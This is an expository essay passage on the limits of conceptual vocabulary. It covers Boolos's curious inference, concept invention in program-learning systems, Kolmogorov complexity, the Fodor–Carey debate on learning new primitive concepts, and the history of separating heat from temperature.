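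The theorem also shows only that a suitable relation exists. To construct one by Kleene's method, we must describe the old language and its axioms from outside. A mind whose only concept is identity can't do that. Whether it could acquire the new relation in some other way is a question about learning.

Pakhomov and Visser also found that if a theory has no finite list of axioms in its own vocabulary, then for every finite extension of this kind there is a strictly weaker one that still has all the old consequences, so no choice of new axioms is the weakest. It is therefore a little misleading to speak of "the" concept that a theory needs, and two minds with the same limit might get past it with different concepts. For example, we could also have said that there are infinitely many things by using a relation that pairs each thing with a partner, never gives two things the same partner, and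 leaves at least one thing that is not the partner of anything.

Hazen calls Kleene's theorem "sort of a converse" to one by William Craig. Craig's theorem says that if a theory adds extra concepts, we can axiomatise its consequences in the old vocabulary using that vocabulary alone, though we may need infinitely many axioms. The philosopher Carl Hempel discussed whether this makes the theoretical concepts of science dispensable. For instance, we could drop VIRUS and keep a list of everything that virology implies about what people can observe. Hempel had two doubts. The list would be unmanageable, and it might not let scientists judge how well one observation supports another, as they do with theories.

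Hilary Putnam's more basic objection was that prediction is not the only purpose of science, and that we want the concept of a virus because we want to talk about viruses. This is hard to answer for anyone who believes that viruses exist. A person with the complete list could predict everything that virologists can about the course of an epidemic, but could not state the theory that explains it.

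### Shorter proofs

New concepts can also lift practical limits, and here even definable ones help. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the logician George Boolos presented an argument about a function f and a property D. If we read his symbols as referring to the whole numbers from 1 upwards, the premises are:

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2.
3. f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y)).
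4. The number 1 has D.
5. If a number has D, so does the next number.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. This is easy to believe, because premises 4 and 5 imply that every number we can reach by counting has D. The difficulty is that f(5, 5) is enormous. By premises 1 and 2, f(1, y) is twice y. Premise 3 then makes f(2, y) equal to 2 to the power y, so f(2, 5) is 32. The value of f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(3, 5) has nearly 20,000 digits. The number f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below it, and f(5, 5) is far larger still.

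The obvious proof that f(5, 5) has D counts up to it: 1 has D, so 2 has D, so 3 has D, and so on. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports Boolos's result that a first-order proof without lemmas needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). There are not enough atoms in the universe to write that proof down. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), adding lemmas to the first-order proof would not help, because the lemma needed is about all properties, and first-order logic can generalize only about things, not about their properties.

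Boolos found a short proof in second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties. In the proof, a property is inductive if 1 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. A number is reachable if it has every inductive property. Adding 1 or 2 to a reachable number gives another reachable number, so f(1, y) is reachable whenever y is. If the same is true of some row x, so that f(x, y) is reachable whenever y is, then it is also true of row x + 1, because that row starts with 2, and premise 3 gives each later value by applying row x to the value before it. Applying this step four times extends the result from row 1 to row 5. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is too. D is inductive, so f(5, 5) has D.

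Benzmüller and colleagues tested how much of this proof a computer could find. Without help, none of the automated theorem provers available in 2022 could solve the problem. When the researchers supplied two shorthand notations, one for being inductive and one for f(x, y) being reachable, several provers found the lemmas and completed a short proof by themselves. In one variant, which combined the two notations into one, a prover called E finished within milliseconds. So almost all the difficulty was in finding the right concepts.

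A mind with second-order logic can define INDUCTIVE, so for that mind the concept is an abbreviation that lifts a practical limit. A mind restricted to first-order logic cannot define it. This expressive limit creates a practical one, because the mind cannot state the lemma that would shorten the proof of Boolos's conclusion. It can state the conclusion, and a proof exists in its own terms, but it will never finish that proof.

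### Shorter searches

A mind also has to find a proof or theory, and longer ones are usually much harder to find. If a solution has 20 steps and each step is one of 10 primitives, there are 10²⁰ candidates, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. If adding one concept shortens the solution to 5 steps, each one of 11 primitives, there are only 11⁵, or 161,051, candidates, and the same computer could check them in less than a thousandth of a second.

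Adding a concept that doesn't shorten the solution makes the search longer. With 11 primitives instead of 10, a 20-step search has nearly seven times as many candidates. Adding ten such concepts would give it about a million times as many.

The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the concept. Suppose the concept packs six steps into one, and the solution uses it three times along with two ordinary steps. There are a million possible runs of six steps. Trying each as the new concept, with 161,051 candidates each time, comes to about 161 billion candidates, which is still hundreds of millions of times fewer than 10²⁰. But at most one in a hundred billion of the 20-step sequences has such a pattern. If instead the concept packs sixteen steps into one and the solution uses it only once, there are 10¹⁶ possible runs to try, and searching for the concept takes more work than the original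 search. Inventing a concept for a single use therefore doesn't reduce the work unless the inventor already has some reason to suspect what the concept is.

One such reason is that the same run of steps has turned up in other problems. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, relies on this. It writes short programs to solve sets of tasks, and works in a cycle:

1. It searches for programs that solve as many of the tasks as possible, using the functions in its current library.
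2. It looks through the successful programs for fragments that recur, and adds a fragment to the library as a new function if doing so makes the library and the programs shorter overall.
3. It goes back to the unsolved tasks with the larger library.

DreamCoder also trains a neural network to guess which functions a task is likely to need, which offsets some of the extra searching that a larger vocabulary requires. New functions can build on earlier ones. For example, a program to sort a list is much shorter if the library already has a function for finding the nth largest number, and that function is easier to write if the library has one for finding the largest. The original primitives could already express everything these functions do, so DreamCoder overcomes a practical limit.

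Researchers in inductive logic programming, who build systems that learn logical rules from examples, have a similar technique called predicate invention. Suppose a system is given facts about who is whose mother and who is whose father, and has to learn the rules for being a grandparent. It needs four rules, since a grandparent can be a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother or a father's father. If it invents a predicate that covers both mothers and fathers, which we would call PARENT, it needs two rules to define that predicate and only one for grandparents. It then needs one more rule for great-grandparents, instead of eight.

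Sometimes an invented predicate lets a theory express something it otherwise could not. An ancestor is a parent, or a parent of a parent, or a parent of a parent of a parent, and so on, and no first-order formula built only from PARENT can express this endless list. With a new predicate, ANCESTOR, a logic program needs only two rules: a parent is an ancestor, and a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor. The program also assumes that nobody is an ancestor unless the rules make them one. Kleene's theorem follows the same pattern, with a new term turning an endless list into a finite one. Machines can invent predicates in narrow settings, but King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers it an unresolved challenge for a machine to invent concepts its designers never specified.

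### When a new concept pays for itself

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) propose two conditions for when a new primitive is worth having. For each task in a family, they measure the length of the shortest solution the mind can find within a search budget, and count the length as infinite if it can find none.

The first condition, amortised compression, is that the primitive's description and the solutions using the enlarged vocabulary must be shorter in total than the solutions without it. The concept that packs six steps into one takes six steps to define and saves five each time it is used, so it adds one step overall if used once and saves four if used twice. The other condition, feasibility extension, is that some tasks that had no solution within the search budget must now have one. With a budget of a billion candidates, the 20-step problem is out of reach with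 10 primitives but easy when the added concept reduces it to 5 steps.

With a fixed search budget, gaining a concept can also put a theory out of a mind's reach. A billion candidates are enough to search every nine-step sequence of 10 primitives, but only every eight-step sequence of 11. A problem with a nine-step solution that doesn't use the new concept was therefore within reach before and now isn't, unless the mind can tell when to leave the concept out of its search.

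Taken literally, the conditions don't work well together. If even one task had no solution without the primitive, the old total is infinite, so any finite new total is smaller, however clumsy the primitive. But if any task remains unsolved after the primitive is added, the new total is also infinite, and the primitive fails the compression condition however useful it is. That condition would make more sense if it applied only to tasks the mind can solve both with and without the primitive.

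Cao and Yang themselves raise a deeper difficulty, which is that both conditions assume we know the family of tasks in advance. The tasks that would justify a new concept may be ones that nobody can formulate without it. Cao and Yang mention entropy and the gene, whose value became clear through later theories and technologies. If so, a mind that kept only concepts that had already proved useful would discard some of the best ones.

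The library functions and the packed runs of steps could all be defined from older primitives. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, gives a rule for when to add a concept that can't be. He models a stock of concepts as a set of axes and each experience as a point. Suppose a mind has only one axis, and two experiences lie at (3, 4) and (1, 2). It can represent only the first coordinate of each, so its errors are 4 and 2, and their squares add up to 20. The mind should add a second axis if this total is greater than a fixed penalty for having another axis, and otherwise accept the errors. It should never add an axis that reduces none of the errors.

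This makes the earlier comparison between lacking a primitive concept and lacking an axis exact, since no combination of positions along one axis gives a position off it. But the model measures each error in a larger space that already includes the missing dimension, so something in the mind must register the second coordinate before the mind has the concept for it. Whether that is possible is a question about how people learn. Amornbunchornvej also counts imagined experiences the same as real ones. In one of his examples, a single odd experience does not justify a new axis, but imagining it twice more does. Some people may arrive at their theories this way, though it is harder to see why that would be rational.

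### How much a choice of concepts can matter

If a good concept can shorten a solution from 20 steps to 5, a mind with a very different stock of concepts might have short theories that are hopelessly long in ours. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s, sets a bound on the difference in length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, relative to a programming language, is the length of the shortest program in that language that outputs the string. A programming language is universal if people can use it to write an interpreter for any other. By the invariance theorem, the lengths of a string's shortest programs in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages but not on the string.

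The proof starts with the shortest program in language B that outputs a given string. Putting an interpreter for B, written in language A, in front of that program gives a program in A that outputs the same string. The shortest program in A is therefore longer than the one in B by at most the length of the interpreter. The same reasoning works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

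In principle, the theorem supports the argument that a lack of concepts never puts a true theory out of people's reach. Suppose that the human stock of concepts amounts to a universal language, as Rule and Piantadosi believe, and that a program could represent any theory. Then we can state any theory that any other such mind can state, including theories nobody has thought of, and our version will be longer by at most a fixed amount. New concepts would not expand what we can express. This conclusion depends on both assumptions, however. The language with only identity is not universal, so the theorem does not apply to its speakers.

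In practice the theorem is a weak guarantee, because c can be any size. Suppose the interpreter for another mind's concepts is 10,000 bits long. Then a theory that takes a million bits in that mind's language takes at most 1 per cent more in ours, but a theory of 500 bits might take 10,500, which is 21 times as long. The interpreter could also be much longer than 10,000 bits, even too long for a person to read in a lifetime.

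Even a modest constant matters a great deal when we have to search for a program, because each additional step multiplies the number of candidates by the number of primitives. Going from 5 steps to 20 adds only 15 steps, but it increases the number of candidates from 161,051 to 10²⁰. The theorem also doesn't limit how long a program takes to run. And, as Cao and Yang note, Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so no general method can find the length of the shortest program.

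There are also strings that no reasonable choice of concepts would shorten. Short programs are so few that, in any language, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves. A mind could have such a string built in as a primitive, but then an interpreter for that mind's language would have to contain the string. If some truths are like this, a mind too small to hold them cannot come to understand them by inventing new concepts.

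For theories that do have a short form, we at least have to add the constant only once. Somebody who has worked through the interpreter and learned its concepts can state the next theory in its short form. This is roughly what happens when a student learns calculus and then studies mechanics. The theorem doesn't establish whether a person could do this with every stock of concepts. Someone might get the right output by following an interpreter line by line and still be unable to reason with its concepts, just as the herders could copy the traders' marks correctly without being able to reason with them.

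## Whether a mind can learn a concept it could not already express

The herders who copy the traders' marks have learned symbols without the concept behind them. Small children do something similar when they recite number words, and the psychologist Susan Carey believes that people can acquire concepts they could not previously express in this way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn such a concept. If he was right, people who overcame expressive limits in the past did so by some process other than learning, and we would need to know which concepts that process can produce before assuming it has no limit.

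### Fodor's argument

Fodor first made the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). In outline, following Rule and Piantadosi, it runs:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only out of concepts she already has.
3. The correct hypothesis has to express the same thing as the concept she is learning.
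4. No combination of other concepts expresses the same thing as a primitive concept.
5. So she could form the correct hypothesis about a primitive concept only if she already had that concept, in which case she would not be learning it.

*Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis 2002) illustrates this with a typical laboratory task. An experimenter shows a participant a series of cards and asks whether each one is "flurg", without telling her that this made-up word means green. The participant says that a card with a green circle is flurg, and hears that she is right. She guesses that "flurg" means circle, but then she gets a red circle wrong, and after a few more cards she settles on green. Psychologists call this concept learning, but without the concept GREEN she could not have framed the correct hypothesis, or even noticed that the flurg cards were green. She learned only which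 of her concepts the experimenter had in mind.

If "flurg" had meant green or square, she could have built the concept from GREEN, OR and SQUARE. In 1975 Fodor was unclear whether to call this learning a concept. Either way, it doesn't increase her expressive power, because she could already form the combination. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to a programming language such as Python. Programmers can write endless new programs in it, but none of them lets the language express anything it couldn't before.

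The argument depends heavily on premise 1, since there are other ways to acquire a concept. Fodor imagined people acquiring one from a blow to the head, a drug or brain surgery. He didn't count these as learning, because the experience provides no evidence about the concept. When someone learns what cows are from meeting cows, the cows are evidence of what COW applies to, and Fodor knew of only one process, hypothesis testing, that uses experience as evidence.

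Statistical learning does not obviously escape the argument. A program can adjust the probability of each hypothesis on a list as evidence comes in, but it can't do this for a hypothesis that isn't on the list. Training a neural network changes the strengths of its connections, but the network's design determines which settings are possible. *Fodor on Concepts* (2013), a defence of Fodor on a linguistics blog, sums this up as "no induction without a hypothesis space".

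### Learned or triggered

If people cannot learn primitive concepts, it matters how many of their concepts are primitive. In 1981 Fodor argued that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is primitive. His main evidence was that attempts to define these concepts fail. The verb "paint" is an example. If to paint something is to cover it with paint, then an exploding paint factory paints the people standing outside. If we add that an agent has to do the covering, then someone who kicks over a bucket of paint paints his shoes. If we add that he must do it on purpose, then Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, but he was really painting a picture on it. And if covering the surface has to be his main purpose, then he painted the tip of his brush each time he dipped it.

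Fodor concluded that CARBURETTOR and almost every other one-word concept are innate. Laurence and Margolis point out that an ordinary adult knows at least 60,000 words, and that the concepts for all the words people haven't coined yet would also have to be innate.

Fodor held that an innate primitive concept can lie unused until some experience triggers it, so his view does not imply that babies think about carburettors. The triggering experience makes the concept available but is not evidence for it. In principle, the experience could be unrelated to the concept, so that seeing a swan for the first time gave somebody the concept SATURN. On this view, a person may come to use more primitives throughout her life, but her biology determines from birth which primitives she could ever use, and so everything she could ever express.

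Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors. Most philosophers and psychologists also reject Fodor's conclusion, and Fodor himself wrote in 1981, "I am not convinced myself." But as Laurence and Margolis complain, rejecting the conclusion does not show which step of the argument is wrong.

By 2008 Fodor had decided he did not need the claim about primitive concepts. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) reconstruct the new version in two premises: nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses, and there is no other way to learn one. To learn GREEN OR TRIANGULAR by testing hypotheses, for example, a learner has to consider whether the concept applies to exactly the things that are green or triangular. According to Fodor, anyone who can consider that already has the concept.

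This version covers more concepts but has less bearing on what people can understand. A mind's stock, as defined here, includes whatever the mind can build, so GREEN OR TRIANGULAR was in the stock before the learner thought of it. Fodor had also stopped claiming that all these concepts must be innate. He suggested that a learner forms a stereotype from experience, and that her brain then turns it into a concept by a purely biological process. He gave few details of how this would work.

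### How children learn to count

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey answers Fodor with a detailed account of how children learn the first few whole numbers. She calls the process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A learner memorises a set of symbols that at first mean little or nothing, then gives them meaning by matching their pattern to something she already understands. Physics students do this too. They can learn that force equals mass times acceleration while knowing only what "equals" and "times" mean. "Force", "mass" and "acceleration" are placeholders until the students have worked with them for a while.

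By Carey's account, a child starts with three ways of representing quantity, none of which can represent exactly seven. The first is a rough sense of amount, enough to tell 10 dots from 20 but not 10 from 11. Newborn babies, rats and pigeons all have it. The second is the ability to keep track of up to three individual things. A baby who sees three crackers holds in mind one symbol for each cracker, but no symbol for the number three. She can still notice that a cracker is missing by matching the ones she remembers to the ones she sees, one at a time. The third comes with language. Before the age of two, children begin to understand words such as "a", "some" and "all".

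For middle-class American children, the process then goes as follows:

1. Shortly after her second birthday, a child can recite the start of the number list while pointing to one thing for each word. The words mean no more to her than "a, b, c".
2. She learns what "one" means. She treats the other number words as if they all meant roughly "some".
3. Seven to nine months later she learns "two", then "three", then "four". Carey suggests that for each word she stores a model of a set, such as a pair, and applies the word to any set that matches the model one for one.
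4. She notices that when she counts three things, the last word she says is the word she already uses for sets of that size.
5. She lines up the two patterns, so that the next word in the list goes with a set that has one more thing in it.
6. She extends this to the rest of the list she knows. If counting a set ends at "six", then after she adds one thing the count will end at "seven".

Children reach the last step at about three and a half or four, one and a half to two years after they learn to recite the list. Psychologists can tell which stage a child is at by asking her to hand over a certain number of objects, estimate the size of a set, or say how many things there will be after somebody adds one. A child who knows only "one" and "two" fails all these tasks for larger numbers. Carey reports that children who succeed on one task succeed on all of them, which is good evidence that they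 have understood something general about counting. It is weaker evidence for Carey's account of how they came to understand it, because the tests compare children before and after the change and don't show the pattern matching that is supposed to happen in between.

Carey holds that SEVEN is a new primitive for the child, because the child could not define it with her earlier concepts. But the herders could define it as three pairs and a single. If a three-year-old has PAIR, SINGLE and a way of joining them, then learning to count only helps her overcome a practical limit. Carey replies that the child has no such parts to combine. Her early understanding of "two" is a stored model and a procedure for matching things to it, and she can't use these to build a definition.

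Carey admits that this is uncertain. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers from logic and a few principles, and she wrote that the logical abilities of infants and toddlers were "virtually unstudied". If children that young turned out to have enough logic to define SEVEN, she would back away from the claim that learning to count increases their expressive power.

A child who has just learned to count also lacks the general concept NUMBER. She has only a rule for perhaps ten number words. About six months later she connects the words with her rough sense of amount. Soon after that, according to Carey, children form an explicit concept of number and conclude that there is no highest number. The herders would need this explicit concept to state their law about merging herds, and an account of how children learn to count to ten does not explain how it forms.

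### Rey's objection and "grue"

Rey (2014) argues in *Innate and Learned* that bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power that Carey wants it to explain. To match the number words to a series of sets, a child has to see that in both, each item is one step beyond the last. Rey thinks that if she can represent that, she can already state the rule and only has to confirm it.

He supports this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Our evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", though the first implies that any emerald not examined before 2100 is blue. GRUE looks like an artificial compound only because we start with GREEN and BLUE. Suppose someone started with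 GRUE and BLEEN, where a bleen thing is blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. For that person GREEN would be the artificial compound, since a green thing is grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise.

The counting child has the same problem. What she knows about "one" to "four" fits the rule that each word means one more than the last. It also fits the rule that each word means one more until "six", after which the meanings start again from one, and it fits infinitely many other rules. Rey infers that the child must be choosing among rules she can already express, since otherwise nothing would lead her to the right one.

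Rey grants that children's minds change. He distinguishes semantic expressive power, which is what a mind could express in principle with the concepts it possesses, from functioning psychological expressive power, which is what it can actually use in thought. Bootstrapping may increase functioning power without changing semantic power. On this view, a concept can be both innate and learned, because the child has it from the start but must work to make it available.

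Carey replies that "possessing" a concept in this sense only means having the potential to end up with it. By that definition, everyone would have to agree that people innately possess QUARK and DEMOCRACY, because some people did end up with them. She prefers to measure expressive power by the concepts a mind can currently use, since a learner has nothing else to work with. She also denies that the child needs the general rule in advance. To notice that three things are one more than two, the child only has to take two away from three, which a child can do by keeping track of individual things.

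As for grue, Carey says that every theory of learning has to explain why people generalise in some ways and not in others. In her view, the strange alternatives never come up. A child who sees her first kangaroo doesn't consider and reject KANGADILE, which applies to kangaroos until 2040 and to crocodiles afterwards. Adult philosophers can invent that concept, but a child's way of learning about animals doesn't produce it.

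This makes it doubtful that the mind already contains unused concepts to choose from, but it doesn't fully explain how a child gets from four cases to a rule for the rest. The University of Warwick's *Carey and Quinian bootstrapping* (2016), a set of lecture notes, compares Carey's appeal to a "crucial induction" to answering the question "How do we learn?" with "We can!" The notes also raise the problem of how a learner could correct a placeholder, since a symbol without a meaning yet can't be false. One possible answer is that a child can make mistakes in counting, as in any game, and learn to avoid them before she knows what counting is for. For example, she might skip a word or point at the same toy twice.

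### A program that learns number words

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model of how a child could learn to count by combining concepts she already has. As Carey describes it, the program starts with 15 primitives, including tests for very small sets (for example, whether a set has exactly one member), logical operations such as "if… then", a way of removing things from a set, and a way of moving to the next word in the count list. The program can also write rules that refer to themselves, though the model penalizes such rules.

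The researchers gave the program sets of one to ten things, each with the right number word. "One" came up far more often than "two", and so on, as in parents' speech. The program then looked for rules, preferably short ones, that produced the right words. It learned "one", "two" and "three" in the same order as children. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, it also found a rule that covers the whole list. If a set has one member, the program says "one". Otherwise, it removes a member, uses the same rule to find the word for what is left, and says the next word in the list.

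Given three pebbles, for example, the program removes one and has two left. It removes another and has one left, which it labels "one". The next word in the list is "two", so that is the word for two pebbles, and the word after that, "three", is the word for all three.

The program learns by testing hypotheses, as Fodor said learners must, and its expressive power never grows. The rule was a possible combination of its primitives from the start. But its behaviour changes abruptly when it finds the rule, because until then it has no word for a set of five or more. So a child's sudden improvement on many tasks at once doesn't prove that she could not have expressed the rule before.

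The philosopher Michael Deigan (2022) disputes that such programs could express everything from the start. Many of them generate hypotheses at random, so a program that has found a rule once may take a very long time to find it again unless it gives the rule a label. He argues that a learner doesn't have a concept until it can bring it to mind reliably. On this view, a program can learn a concept without already having it, but on the definitions used here, a program that labels a combination it could already form has overcome only a practical limit.

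The program's bias toward short rules may also help it avoid grue-like alternatives. A rule that starts again after "six" is longer because it needs an extra condition. But with different primitives, that rule could have been the shorter one, so this solution depends on the primitives the researchers chose.

The psychologist Lance Rips and his colleagues made a related criticism in 2013, which Carey endorses. The model has only the 15 primitives its builders supplied, all useful for counting, and it doesn't explain how a child would pick these out from everything else a three-year-old knows. Ignoring grammar, there are about 760,000 ways to fill five places from 15 primitives, but nearly a trillion from 250. Carey thinks that even 11,000 hypotheses are far too many for a child to consider. She adds that nobody has shown that toddlers have the logic the model uses, and that the model learns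 each number word independently, so learning "one" doesn't help it learn "two".

These are good reasons to doubt that children search the way the program does. But they don't show that children gain expressive power, because a child might find the same combination by a better-directed search.

### A parrot and four monkeys

Carey's evidence that a learner can extend number words without such a search comes partly from Alex, an African grey parrot. Alex had learned to use "one" to "six" correctly for sets of objects and for plastic numerals. His trainer, Irene Pepperberg, then spent about a year teaching him names for the numerals 7 and 8, without any hint that they stood for quantities. He then learned in a few hours that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8.

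Nobody had used the new names while showing him seven or eight things. But the first time somebody asked him how many treats were in a set of seven, he gave the right answer. For eight treats he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. When his trainers showed him groups of coloured blocks and asked which colour there were seven or eight of, he was right 11 times out of 12. Nothing in his training ruled out "seven" meaning twenty, and Carey says he got no feedback on his answers.

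Alex was a single bird with about thirty years of training. He had never learned a count list, so he can't have taken the step that Carey attributes to children. She also doesn't know how finely he could tell amounts apart. If he could already tell seven things from eight by looking, he attached new words to quantities he could represent before, and Rey could accept that.

Monkeys seem capable of part of the process. Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2009) taught four young rhesus macaques to choose the larger of two groups of dots and, on alternate days, the later of two symbols in an arbitrary list of 21. The monkeys received more juice or water for larger groups and later symbols. When they first had to choose between a group of dots and a symbol, they picked whichever brought the larger reward. Carey takes this to show that matching one ordered series to another comes naturally to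 primates. But the rewards had already linked both series to amounts of liquid, and the monkeys did not go on to work out what a new symbol meant.

### Acquiring concepts without testing hypotheses

Carey also rejects Fodor's premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. People memorise telephone numbers, and rats come to avoid a food that was followed by sickness, without comparing rival hypotheses. Young indigo buntings, which migrate at night, learn which way is north by watching the sky turn and storing the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. They did not choose it from a stored list of possibilities. However, Rule and Piantadosi suggest that the birds may only be filling in a detail of a representation they were born with, and it isn't clear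 that this representation is a concept.

People's concepts of animals are a better example. Laurence and Margolis suggest that children learn them with the help of a tendency to group things by shape and a tendency to assume that members of a natural kind share some hidden nature. Carey describes a similar process, in which a child who sees her first kangaroo stores what it looks like and forms a new concept for anything of the same kind. The child doesn't define KANGAROO, and anything she believes about kangaroos may turn out to be wrong.

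This resembles naming an insect by pointing at it, because the world supplies something that the child's older concepts do not. She still needs some idea of a kind, and the Warwick notes point out that the word "that" could pick out an animal or a threat. A more serious problem for anyone who hopes to acquire every missing concept this way is that it works best for things we can meet, and nobody forms the concept NUMBER by meeting a number.

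Margolis and Laurence also dispute Fodor's claim that testing a hypothesis requires having the concept first. They imagine a dancer who missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves, and tries to learn the sequence by watching. After several corrections, she realises she has left out only one move, just before the final turn. She is now sure of the answer, although she has not yet put the whole sequence together in her mind. When she does, she has a new concept that she reached through evidence. This is a good answer to Fodor's 2008 argument about complex concepts, but it doesn't extend to primitive ones, because the dancer already had a concept of each move.

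The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2011) rejects a more basic assumption, that psychologists can explain how someone acquired a concept only by showing that it followed rationally from the content of what she already thought. Some steps may be mechanical. For example, Carey thinks the "three" in the memorised list and the "three" a child uses for small sets probably become connected simply because they share a label.

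Fodor could reply that a mechanical step isn't learning, and his own 2008 theory relies on such a step. The disagreement is then largely about the word "learning". A person who gets a new primitive concept by triggering can state theories that she couldn't state before, whether the experience was evidence or only a cause.

### The limit that remains

Fodor's reasoning holds for a mind that can gain concepts only by testing combinations of the ones it has. Such a mind can get around practical limits but not expressive ones, and it would face an acquisition limit for any primitive it lacked. Whether human minds work this way depends partly on whether bootstrapping produces new primitives, and Carey's evidence on counting does not settle that question.

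Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning can't increase what a mind could express with unlimited time and memory. They think this is harmless for people because they believe human minds can already express any computation. The mind's primitives also don't have to be concepts. A computer file is made of bits, not smaller files, and CARBURETTOR could similarly be a pattern of operations much simpler than any concept. Evolution would then have needed to supply only enough simple operations, not anything specific to carburettors. The mind's expressive power would still be fixed from birth, but it would match that of any computer, and only practical limits would remain.

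If Rule and Piantadosi are wrong about this, people may also have an acquisition limit. Every way of gaining concepts can produce some and not others. Carey notes that a bunting could not learn which way is north from a sky in which the stars were equally spaced. People can gain a far wider range of concepts, because they make up symbols, teach them to each other and use the results of one round of bootstrapping in the next. Fodor thought that some truths might still lie outside that range. His argument doesn't show that any do, because it rules out only hypothesis testing as a way to acquire a missing primitive and doesn't show whether any primitive is missing. Even if Carey is right that children gain new primitives when they learn to count, a series of similar steps may not lead to every concept that a true theory needs.

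## What the history of new concepts shows about those still missing

People have acquired many new concepts, and the argument that they can always invent the ones they lack relies on this record. But the inventions differ more than the argument implies. The scientists who separated heat from temperature, the mathematicians who accepted square roots of negative numbers, and the group of American women who named sexual harassment overcame different kinds of limits and took very different lengths of time.

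### Heat and temperature

Between 1657 and 1667, the Accademia del Cimento, a group of experimenters in Florence, made some of the earliest systematic studies of heat. Their instruments were good. Their usual weather thermometer had 50 degrees and read 13.5 in melting ice and about 40 in the summer sun, according to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*. They were also open-minded enough about cold to test whether a mirror reflects the cold of ice as it reflects the heat of burning embers, as Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento* describes.

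Carey and a fellow psychologist, Marianne Wiser, studied the academy's reports for *When Heat and Temperature Were One* (1983) and concluded that the Florentines had a single concept where we have two, heat and temperature. A bath and a cup of tea may be at the same temperature, but it takes far more heat to warm the bath. The Florentines thought of hot things as sources that send out heat and cold things as sources that send out cold, and they used thermometers to register how strong the heat or cold was. On Wiser and Carey's reading, this strength had some of the properties of temperature and some of the properties of heat. The Florentines therefore did not ask how much heat one body loses and another gains as the two become equally hot.

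The Scottish chemist Joseph Black separated the concepts of heat and temperature in about 1760, partly because of an experiment Daniel Fahrenheit had done decades earlier. In the figures Black gave his students, water at 100 degrees Fahrenheit mixed with an equal volume of mercury at 150 degrees settles at 120. The mercury has cooled by 30 degrees, but the water has warmed by only 20. If heat is what a thermometer shows, 10 degrees of it have disappeared. Black said instead that the water had gained as much heat as the mercury had lost, and that the same amount of heat changes the temperature of mercury more than that of water.

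Black also hung two flasks in a large hall at about 47 degrees, one holding water at 33 degrees and the other the same weight of ice. The water warmed by 7 degrees, to 40, in half an hour. The ice took ten and a half hours, 21 times as long, to melt and reach 40. If it absorbed heat at the same rate as the water, it took in enough to warm the water by 147 degrees, but its temperature rose by only 8. Black concluded that the remaining heat, about 139 degrees' worth, had gone into melting the ice. Someone with only the Florentine concept would have had to say that the ice received heat all day and hardly got hotter, which sounds like a contradiction.

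Black's work came about ninety years after the academy published its reports. A lack of evidence doesn't fully explain the delay, since Fahrenheit's mixing experiment had been in print for nearly thirty years before Black explained it.

In *On differentiation*, Smith calls this kind of change differentiation and gives another example, Galileo's distinction between average velocity and velocity at an instant. Scientists can also improve a theory by merging concepts rather than adding new ones, as Galileo did when he dropped Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion.

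It is hard to say whether QUANTITY OF HEAT was a new primitive. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured the heat a body gives off by weighing the ice it melts. The Florentines had ice and scales, so they could have defined a quantity this way and used it to report many of Black's results. But they would have had little reason to think that the same quantity passes between mercury and water when no ice is present. To say that, they needed the idea of something that bodies exchange without loss, and it is less obvious that they could have built this idea from the concepts they had.

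### Kuhn's incommensurability

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the theories on either side of a change like this are incommensurable. He took the word from mathematics, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Similarly, Kuhn thought there may be no neutral language in which we can state both an old theory and its successor without losing something. He later limited the claim to small clusters of terms that people have to learn together.

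The Florentine word for heat shows what he meant. If we translate it as "temperature", the Florentines seem to say that temperature streams out of a fire. If we translate it as "heat", they seem to think that a thermometer measures quantities of heat, which it doesn't. We could choose whichever word makes sense in each sentence, but this would spoil their reasoning. A Florentine might argue that a large fire sends out more heat than a small one, that a thermometer shows how much heat there is, and that the large fire must therefore be hotter. In our translation he changes the subject halfway through. In his own terms he was talking about one thing throughout, and his mistake was to treat two different quantities as one.

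Critics objected that historians such as Kuhn describe the old theories perfectly well in modern English. Kuhn replied that learning a language is different from translating it. A historian can learn to reason with the Florentine concept, as a child learns a first language, and can then teach it to readers by explaining how the Florentines used it. Incommensurability is therefore an expressive limit rather than an acquisition limit. People can't state either theory using only the other's concepts, but they can learn the concepts they lack.

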